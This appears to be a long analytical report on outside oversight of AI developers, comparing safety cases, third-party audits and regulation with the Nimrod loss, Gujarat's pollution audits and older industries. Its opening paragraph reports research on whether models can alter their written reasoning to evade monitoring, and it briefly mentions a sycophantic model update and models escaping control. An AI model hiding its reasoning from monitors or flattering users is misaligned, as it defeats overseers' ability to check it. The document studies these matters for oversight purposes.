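Some evidence suggests that written reasoning is still worth monitoring. Researchers at OpenAI and several universities tested whether 13 models could alter their reasoning when instructed to, for example by avoiding certain words. Shivam reports in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* that the models succeeded between 0.1% and about 15.4% of the time. The study measured how well models follow such instructions, not what repeated training might do to their reasoning. The researchers also warned that more advanced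 models might be better at altering their reasoning, so a developer would need to repeat the check for each new model.

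## Safety cases and auditors paid by the firms they check

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a long-range reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Eighteen months earlier, Britain's Ministry of Defence had finished a formal argument that the Nimrod was safe, and an outside company had signed off the main part of the work as independent adviser. Some AI developers and lawmakers now want similar arguments and outside checks for AI models.

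### What a safety case is for

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, a guide from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, traces the idea to a 1974 change in British safety law. Until then, the law consisted mostly of detailed rules for particular industries, which officials wrote after accidents and struggled to keep up to date. The new law set general goals and left companies to work out how to meet them, and many hazardous industries began to use safety cases to show how they had done so. After an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry under Lord Cullen led to a legal requirement for safety cases offshore.

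Cullen wanted an operator to use its safety case to show itself that its work was safe, and to keep discussing the case with the regulator. This approach addresses a weakness of fixed rules, which cover only the hazards their writers foresaw. But the people who write a safety case usually know which conclusion their employer wants.

### The Nimrod was "safe anyway"

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes of the loss. He concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. Engineers had fitted the duct in about 1969, attached more equipment to it in about 1979, and added permanent refuelling equipment to the plane in about 1989.

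BAE Systems, the manufacturer, replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Some doubt remains about where the fuel came from because most of the wreckage disappeared. But every source Haddon-Cave thought possible involved the same hot duct, which a competent safety case would have dealt with whatever the fuel's source.

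The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his executive summary (Parallel Project Training, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who held that assumption treated the search for hazards as paperwork.

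The flying record was also weaker evidence than it looked. By 2004 the Nimrod had been in service for 35 years, but only about 15 of those were with the permanent refuelling equipment that probably let the fuel escape. That November, while work on the safety case continued, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

BAE wrote the first two phases of the safety case, and a project team at the ministry wrote the third. When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "open" (unresolved) and 30% "unclassified" (with no risk rating). The fire hazard from the hot-air duct was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose the size of these gaps and gave the impression that it had finished the job. The project team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read BAE's reports carefully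 and later rated the duct hazard "tolerable".

### How the independent adviser came to sign

The independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, never clarified what its role involved. The person it sent to the critical handover meeting knew too little about the work, and QinetiQ asked no intelligent questions at the meetings. It then signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports.

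QinetiQ was advising the ministry, not BAE, so this was not simply a company paying for a favourable opinion. But the ministry's team also wanted to finish the safety case, and nobody verified that QinetiQ had checked anything. If an adviser signed a report without reading it, the ministry was unlikely to notice until something went wrong with a plane.

The ministry's logistics organisation was then trying to cut costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave wrote that safety had "slipped off the top of the agenda", in a part of the review reposted as UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*. He rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety", and instead blamed its structure, culture and procedures. By his account, the ministry's actual goal shifted towards saving money without anyone deciding that safety mattered less.

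Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to write shorter, more relevant documents itself and to call them "risk cases". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but not the new name, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The name alone would probably have changed little, but the reason for it was sound. Engineers who have to show that a plane is safe tend to collect reassuring evidence, and they would have to look for hazards if they were asked what could destroy it instead.

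The government created the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010 to regulate military flying. Its manual acknowledges that safety cases were still too often collections of evidence with no argument connecting the evidence. Haddon-Cave (2017) told the nuclear industry in *Zen and Safety Cases* that the old system had produced "paper safety". The faults he listed included audits that looked only at process, which would not have shown that the duct was dangerous.

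### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat compared two arrangements in the same places at the same time. It therefore provides better evidence than a single disaster, which can't show whether a different arrangement would have made the adviser more careful. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

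From 1996 Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and then reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, an audit firm couldn't check the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to work. But the average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

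The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers chose about half at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the others under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A common pool paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees for each plant.
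- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, chosen at random, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees a plant and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty between the two groups. The table's first two rows cover soot and dust from boiler chimneys, and the third covers all the main pollutants.

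| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors apparently chose figures just below the limit because these showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

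Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, a research network that several of the economists belong to, puts the drop at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The size of the drop depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

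The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Honest audits probably had this effect because the worst polluters were far more likely to face serious penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

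### What made the auditors honest

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. In the second year, though, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at plants in the new system. The results therefore don't depend on better auditors having joined it. Extra income alone is also an unlikely explanation, because a firm could have spent the money on better work at all the plants it audited.

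Reported pollution rose sharply when the payments for accuracy began, which suggests that the payments helped. However, the researchers introduced them for every auditor in the new system at once, so they had no randomly chosen group without the payments for comparison.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. If nobody repeats an auditor's readings, the auditor can take a bribe or keep a higher fee without doing the work. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable to an auditor even when somebody occasionally repeats a reading. If the fee is too low to cover the cost of measurements, an honest auditor loses money.

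Repeating a fairly small share of readings can strongly deter auditors from inventing them. Suppose an auditor invents one reading at each of ten plants, and a college has an independent 20% chance of repeating each one. The chance that the college repeats at least one invented reading is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A regulator can therefore monitor auditors without repeating every audit.

Gujarat adopted much of the system statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and the plants pay a fixed price. The rules also require someone to double-check auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Plants again pay for their own audits, but they can't choose a lenient auditor or offer a higher fee for a good result.

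### When nobody agrees on the measurement

A college can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney again with the same equipment and comparing the two numbers. AI evaluators have no agreed way to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon or would escape human control. Two honest evaluators may reach different conclusions, and the disasters they are trying to predict may be too rare to show who was right.

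This could undermine payments for accuracy. Suppose one AI model in ten is dangerous, and a regulator pays auditors according to how often they agree with a second evaluation. One auditor honestly tests every model, while a lazy auditor tests none and always reports "safe".

| How often an honest evaluation is right | Honest auditor agrees with the second evaluation | Lazy auditor agrees with the second evaluation |
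|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 86% |
| 80% | 68% | 74% |

An honest auditor earns more than a lazy one if evaluations are right 95% of the time, but less if they are right only 80% of the time, assuming that the two evaluations make errors independently. A regulator could reduce the problem by paying more for a correct warning than for a correct "safe" verdict, but it would still need a way to find out which warnings were correct.

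Other features of the trial may not carry over to AI either. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to assign among hundreds of plants, but few organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models, and some of them may want work from the same few developers. An evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated audits, such as those of company accounts, where a new auditor has to learn the client's books.

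Many of an AI auditor's checks would still be factual. A second team can check whether a developer ran the tests it reported, whether the released model has the promised filters, and who can copy the model's files. It can also rerun a fixed set of prompts and compare the scores. Gujarat's methods should work reasonably well for these questions. They would have exposed an adviser who signed reports without reading them, but they are much less useful for deciding whether an unfamiliar hazard is tolerable.

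### Who would check AI developers

American lawmakers and AI companies proposed several kinds of outside checks in 2025 and 2026. The checks in the last three rows of the table are voluntary, so unless a company signs a binding contract, it can choose the checker and end the arrangement.

| Plan | Who chooses and pays | Who can dismiss the checker | What becomes public | Position in December 2026 |
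|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, by hiring another | Audit results, under rules set by the law | Signed in July; audits begin in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The developer, from a list of approved certifiers | The developer can switch; the state can withdraw approval | A yearly report from each certifier | Not in force |
| California AB 1405 | The auditor's client | The client | A register of auditors | Not in force |
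| White House accord | The company | The company | No legal duty to publish | Signed in September |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | The company | No legal duty to publish | Pledged in September |
| Safety cases before training | The developer, which also writes the case | The developer | No legal duty to publish | A proposal |

Illinois's law is the strongest of these because it is compulsory. Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire the auditor itself (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law also sets requirements for auditors' access and for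 publishing the results, according to a summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from developers' own reports to independent verification. Gujarat's auditors were also nominally independent before 2009, and 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance. The Illinois law has the same central weakness, because a developer that dislikes a strict auditor can look for a more lenient one the next year. Publication helps because other researchers can criticise a careless audit, but they can't repeat it without access to the developer's systems. The law's protections for employees who report safety problems, described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), may be a better check on the auditor, since staff will often know if an auditor has missed something.

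A compliance audit may also miss the danger. Developers write their own safety frameworks, so an auditor could confirm that a company had followed a weak one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were those that risked losing their electricity.

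Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the rules on frameworks and audits take effect later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). No developer has yet been audited under it. Illinois could use the year before audits begin to assign auditors to developers and pay for a second team to repeat some of their tests. This legal change would cost little compared with the audits and would not require agreement on how to measure catastrophic risk.

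California legislators introduced two other designs in 2025. In its original form, SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. This would have given developers a strong reason to get certified and to choose the easiest certifier. The attorney general's power to withdraw approval would have limited how lenient a certifier could be, though probably only after something had gone wrong.

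AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require auditors to register with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest, and would let the public report misconduct. These requirements are sensible, but Gujarat's auditors invented readings despite certificates, qualifications and the threat of disqualification. Registration is more useful if somebody repeats part of the work and can show that an auditor got it wrong.

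Neither bill became law in 2025. Ordinary California bills passed in 2026 take effect in January 2027 at the earliest, so neither bill could have changed AI audits yet.

The White House accord covers a committee of the company's board as well as an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press. If the committee hires the auditor and hears the findings directly, the managers whose work is under review would have less influence over the audit. But the directors answer to shareholders who want products released. A company could also replace its auditor, or stop using one, without breaking the law.

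Anthropic and OpenAI's pledge to admit embedded evaluators could give outsiders a much better view than a yearly audit. Gujarat's plants knew in advance when their auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls only on that day. An evaluator who works inside a developer can see what happens between formal tests and hear staff discuss problems, as INPO's visiting teams do at nuclear plants. But INPO's influence depended on a regulator that could close a plant, and no regulator with that power backs the evaluators.

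Working so closely together could also make an evaluator reluctant to criticise the company. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. But in their own study, the same auditors became much more honest when their incentives changed. For embedded evaluators, the most useful protections would be a fixed term, funding the company can't withdraw, and the right to publish a warning without its permission. Without these, they would be in a similar position to the Boeing employees who certified planes for the FAA while on Boeing's payroll.

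OpenAI has also called for developers to prepare safety cases before major training runs. This is better timing than for the Nimrod's safety case, which the ministry began when the plane had been flying for three decades and grounding it would have been very disruptive. Changing or cancelling a training run is cheaper before it starts, although the developer may already have reserved expensive computers. But the evidence will be weaker, because the model doesn't exist yet and the developer has to predict its abilities from earlier models.

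Since OpenAI's own leaders decide whether to go ahead, a safety case could become a document that staff complete after the decision. A reviewer could guard against this by asking how many hazards were unresolved when training began, and whether any safety case had ever stopped or changed a training run. The Nimrod safety case would have failed the first test because it left hazards unresolved, but apparently nobody read it.

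## How far the comparison between AI developers and older industries holds

People who propose audits and safety cases for AI assume that AI developers resemble the companies that run reactors and build aircraft. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* and argue that AI developers are predisposed to drift towards disaster, however capable their models become.

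### Four conditions and three disasters

Their argument has four steps:

1. Research on organisational failure repeatedly finds four conditions. Production pressure shifts the burden of proof to whoever urges caution. False assurance leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. Structural secrecy means that divisions between departments keep warnings from people who could act on them. Oversight weakens as regulators grow close to the companies they regulate.
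2. The Challenger launch, the Three Mile Island accident and the 737 MAX crashes show these conditions at work.
3. All four are present at AI developers.
4. They operate through ordinary safety procedures, so a developer could complete every required test and review and still cause a catastrophe.

This account doesn't require anyone to be reckless or dishonest. Its weakest point is the choice of cases. Suppose 1,000 organisations run dangerous technology and ten have a disaster, all ten with the four conditions. If 900 of the 1,000 have the conditions, about 1 in 90 of those had a disaster, but if only 20 have them, half did. Someone who studied only the ten disasters couldn't tell which was true. Production pressure and separate departments are so common that the first case may be nearer the truth.

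Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how the conditions operate but not how often they end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But the review covered research that applied the idea of normalised deviance, so it can't show how often the conditions end in failure either.

Two of the three cases can also be read in other ways. Barkett and colleagues say their reading of Three Mile Island complements Perrow's, because operators there had become used to handling anomalies informally. The 737 MAX is better evidence of pressure and weak oversight than of normalisation, because no run of harmless failures preceded the crashes.

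### Are the four conditions present at AI developers?

The evidence for production pressure is good. Barkett and colleagues rely largely on theory and commentary, including the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, but OpenAI's testers have complained that they were given days to do work that once took months. The pauses of 2026 show that developers sometimes resist this pressure.

Some writers who compare AI developers with older industries cite benchmark scores and uneventful releases as sources of false assurance. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update fits this comparison, since the company trusted good results over its testers' unease. The break-in at Hugging Face fits less well, because OpenAI responded by tightening its safeguards and delaying training, whereas NASA came to accept O-ring erosion on the space shuttle.

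The evidence for structural secrecy, in which warnings never reach managers, is weaker. It comes mainly from safety researchers who resigned and said that products had taken priority. Staff who leave in protest are more likely to speak publicly than those who are satisfied. The researchers also often describe managers who heard a warning and overruled it, which is production pressure rather than structural secrecy.

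Outside oversight of AI developers is weak because the companies write, apply and enforce most of their own rules. But it hasn't eroded, since American developers never had a strong regulator. Illinois's audits will add some oversight from 2028. Barkett and colleagues have a better argument about expertise. People acquire it mostly by building frontier models, so outsiders may fall further behind each year.

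They concede that "consistency is not proof", since resignations and revised safety policies could be signs of drift or of companies learning under difficult conditions. They suggest comparing the dates of policy changes with those of other events. Changes should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, but follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if companies are drifting.

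The results so far are mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI both added exceptions for careless competitors in spring 2025, and Anthropic went further in 2026, which fits drift. OpenAI tightened its safeguards in August 2026 after a break-in, which fits learning. The test will rarely separate drift from learning clearly, because a powerful new model can bring evidence of danger and pressure from rivals at the same time.

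### Safety culture as something to install

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of how well a model performs), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that AI is too new for older lessons to apply. They start from systems safety, a branch of engineering that traces accidents to interactions among people, machines and organisations.

They argue that AI companies reward releases and growth while safety reviewers lack a veto. One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank, where risk staff ran a test showing that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio. The staff responded by changing the assumptions in the bank's risk model, a clear case of people changing a standard when it constrains them. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed in a run by depositors.

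Kroll and colleagues also describe cultures of permanent rush. At Chernobyl, managers delayed the safety test for hours so that nearby factories could meet their production quotas, and left it to a night shift that didn't recognise the danger. They also cite the American submarine Scorpion, which sank in 1968 after the Navy had shortened its overhaul and left out safety work, but this is weaker evidence because nobody has established why it sank. For AI companies, they cite the industry's general habits and its fear of losing out to competitors, and give little evidence from inside particular developers.

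Their third concern is symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts the appearance of safety without changing its decisions. The Nimrod safety case was close to this. Documents can help people discuss a risk, but somebody has to test whether a given document reduces it.

The usual remedy is a better safety culture, but Kroll and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, warn that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system that a company can install. A company can appoint an official critic, for example, but experiments have found that devil's advocates have limited effect when colleagues know the dissent is only a role. A junior pilot's right to overrule a captain is useful only if the airline has already decided to accept the cost. The warning also applies to Barkett and colleagues' proposal to teach AI staff about the normalisation of deviance.

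Kroll and colleagues' best example of a commitment that holds comes from the software industry. Large internet companies give some services an "error budget", which limits how long they can be down. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. After that, the company delays new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can often override the rule, but the company deliberately makes this difficult. The method works because outages are frequent, easy to measure and immediately expensive. An AI developer can't use an error budget for catastrophes because even one would be unacceptable.

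### Who decides how safe is safe enough

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) objects that AI developers choose for themselves how much risk the public should bear. The paper is mainly about military uses of AI, but the argument applies more broadly.

They contrast AI with nuclear power, where they trace the idea of a risk threshold to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should estimate a risk and leave society to decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of 1 death a year for every 10,000 people, about the risk of everyday life, and a design target of 1 in 100 million. In a population of a million, the limit would allow 100 deaths a year and the target one death a century. (Khlaaf and Myers West's footnote puts the target at 0.1 deaths a year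 per million, which doesn't match.)

AI developers' thresholds usually have no such numbers. For instance, they refer to a "large-scale catastrophe" without saying how likely or how large. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that technologists have thereby taken over the decision about how many deaths are acceptable, and that technologists justify looser standards by pointing to a race with China.

Other researchers support the factual part of this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for biological weapons identify a real concern but are too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores a framework with OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds at 0% for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk.

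Nuclear power didn't begin with public thresholds either. The NRC adopted numerical safety goals in 1986, nearly three decades after the first American commercial plant started up. Starr had worked to commercialise reactors, so the early proposals also came from a technologist with an interest in the result. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that agreeing on thresholds can take decades. Unlike AI models, though, reactors needed a licence while the thresholds were being worked out.

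A more serious difficulty is that a numerical limit is useful only if somebody can estimate the risk. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them. Even for reactors, a mature technology, NRC staff underestimated the risk at Davis-Besse by a factor of about 100. A developer required to show that its model had less than a 1 in a million chance of causing a disaster could produce a figure that nobody could check. Capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, are at least partly testable. This is a good reason to use them for now, but it doesn't explain why companies should set them.

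Khlaaf and Myers West also blame organisations focused on "AI safety" for the loose standards, but this is too simple. One such organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticises the companies for much the same failure in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. MIRI thinks artificial superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, and it invites developers who disagree to quantify their beliefs.

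*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) offers some support to both sides. It finds that developers' practices often conflict with established risk management, but also that scientists lack a stable consensus on which to base standards.

Safety engineers at the University of York are more confident that the old methods carry over to AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that test flights are only part of the evidence. In safety cases for AI, developers mostly argue at release that tests have found no danger. If developers call their work a safety case but don't follow the method, the record of older industries gives no reason to trust the result.

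### Differences that change the incentives

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes nuclear energy as the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. But the two industries' incentives differ in several ways, and most of these differences make safety goals more likely to drift at AI developers.

Refinery engineers know what happens when a distillation tower overfills, so they can choose a relevant indicator, such as the liquid level. Nobody knows which measurable property of an AI model would warn of a loss of control. This makes an AI developer's safety goals more likely to drift from safety, because its scores can improve while the danger grows. Indicators can also miss hazards in older industries, as they did with the corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Kroll and colleagues note that software is easier to trace than most machinery, which could help investigators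 after a failure.

A reactor can run for decades, so its owner has time to learn how it fails. A developer that replaces its main model every six months has much less time to learn about each one, and the next may fail differently. This makes the developer's safety goals more likely to drift from safety where rare disasters are concerned. Drift is less likely for common faults, because hundreds of millions of users can expose one within days, as they did with the GPT-4o update.

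A new reactor earns its owner nothing until a regulator licenses it to operate, so the owner has a reason to produce evidence of safety. An AI developer can usually start earning as soon as it decides that its own evidence is sufficient. This makes its safety goals more likely to drift from safety, although a licence doesn't prevent drift. Boeing's need for FAA approval, for example, gave its staff a reason to play down MCAS.

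**Liability and insurance.** *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains that the Price-Anderson Act required reactor operators to carry insurance and made them strictly liable, so victims need not prove negligence. AI developers have no comparable scheme. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that existing policies probably cover most small AI accidents but exclude some losses, such as those from failures of critical infrastructure. Catastrophes are largely uninsured, so insurers have little reason to inspect developers' precautions against them.

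A company also can't lose more than it has, so one worth $100 billion has little financial reason to treat a $500 billion disaster as worse than a $100 billion one. These gaps make AI companies' safety goals more likely to drift from safety, but the difference from nuclear power is smaller than it first appears, because the Price-Anderson Act also caps what nuclear operators pay.

Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so his employer could benefit from the compulsory catastrophe cover he proposes. But he doesn't consider inability to pay claims the industry's main problem. In 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion, he thought a $20 billion claim might bankrupt some AI start-ups. Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Any compulsory scheme would have to define "AI incident", and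 *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* expects disputes over the definition.

Trout puts more weight on competition for customers. In early 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its previous year's revenue, which makes sense only if they expected it to win a large share of a much bigger market. The regional utilities of the 1980s did not compete this way. Even after deregulation, keeping a reactor running for an extra week didn't win an owner a rival's customers for the next decade.

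Competition makes safety goals more likely to drift from safety where the danger is rare and customers can't see it, but it may help where customers can see the danger. For example, a developer that stopped its models from inventing facts would win business, so Trout expects companies to work hard on that problem without being told to.

**Harm to competitors.** Three Mile Island was costly for every reactor owner, but regulators let Airbus's planes keep flying after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. An AI disaster could likewise hurt every developer or only the one responsible. Trout thinks an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage every developer's reputation, which gives each of them a reason to want the others to be careful. This could make divergence less likely, but only if the companies can act on it. AI developers have no equivalent of INPO, so for now part of the harm from a careless company's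 accidents can fall on its rivals.

### Can an organisation keep safety first under pressure?

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that ran dangerous technology with remarkably few serious accidents. They looked at Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Researchers now call these high-reliability organisations.

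Kroll and colleagues describe organizations whose staff treat small irregularities as warnings, check one another's work independently, and investigate failures to improve the system rather than to find a culprit. In a story often told about the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson, a sailor reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The commander sent the planes already in the air to bases on land while the crew searched, and the sailor received praise the next day.

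*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses this research to argue that extreme rigour can prevent disasters, and counts nuclear plants among the organisations that "consistently avoid catastrophe". At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, only a thin layer of steel prevented one. Because the Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records and Barkett and colleagues chose disasters, neither group can show how often the features it describes lead to those outcomes.

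The political scientist Scott Sagan challenged the optimistic view in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He found a long series of near-disasters in the American military's control of nuclear weapons, which should have been a favourable case for high-reliability theory because the stakes were obvious and the military had money, discipline and backup systems.

One false alarm happened in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault instead set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

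The alarm, itself a safety measure, created the danger. Sagan argued that backup systems can do this because they make an organisation more complicated. He also thought organisations learn poorly from near-disasters, because the people involved have careers and budgets to protect and prefer to report that the system worked. In his view, safety is one of several aims that compete inside any large organisation, even when its leaders sincerely put it first.

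La Porte replied that Sagan had attacked a stronger theory than the Berkeley group held. The group had described how a few unusual organisations worked, without claiming that they were immune to accidents or that others could easily copy them. The lack of an accidental nuclear explosion doesn't show who was right, since it could be due to good management or luck.

The conditions the successful organisations worked under matter as much to the comparison with AI developers as their habits do. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control have public funding and no commercial rivals. Diablo Canyon had NRC inspectors and an independent safety committee. Airlines and the reactors sold after deregulation face competition, but a regulator can stop them operating. Internet companies keep their services reliable without such a regulator, but they learn about an outage within minutes and start losing money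 at once. A frontier developer trying to prevent a rare catastrophe has strong rivals, no regulator that licenses its models, and little feedback before one happens. None of these successes shows that an organisation can reliably keep safety first under all three of those conditions.
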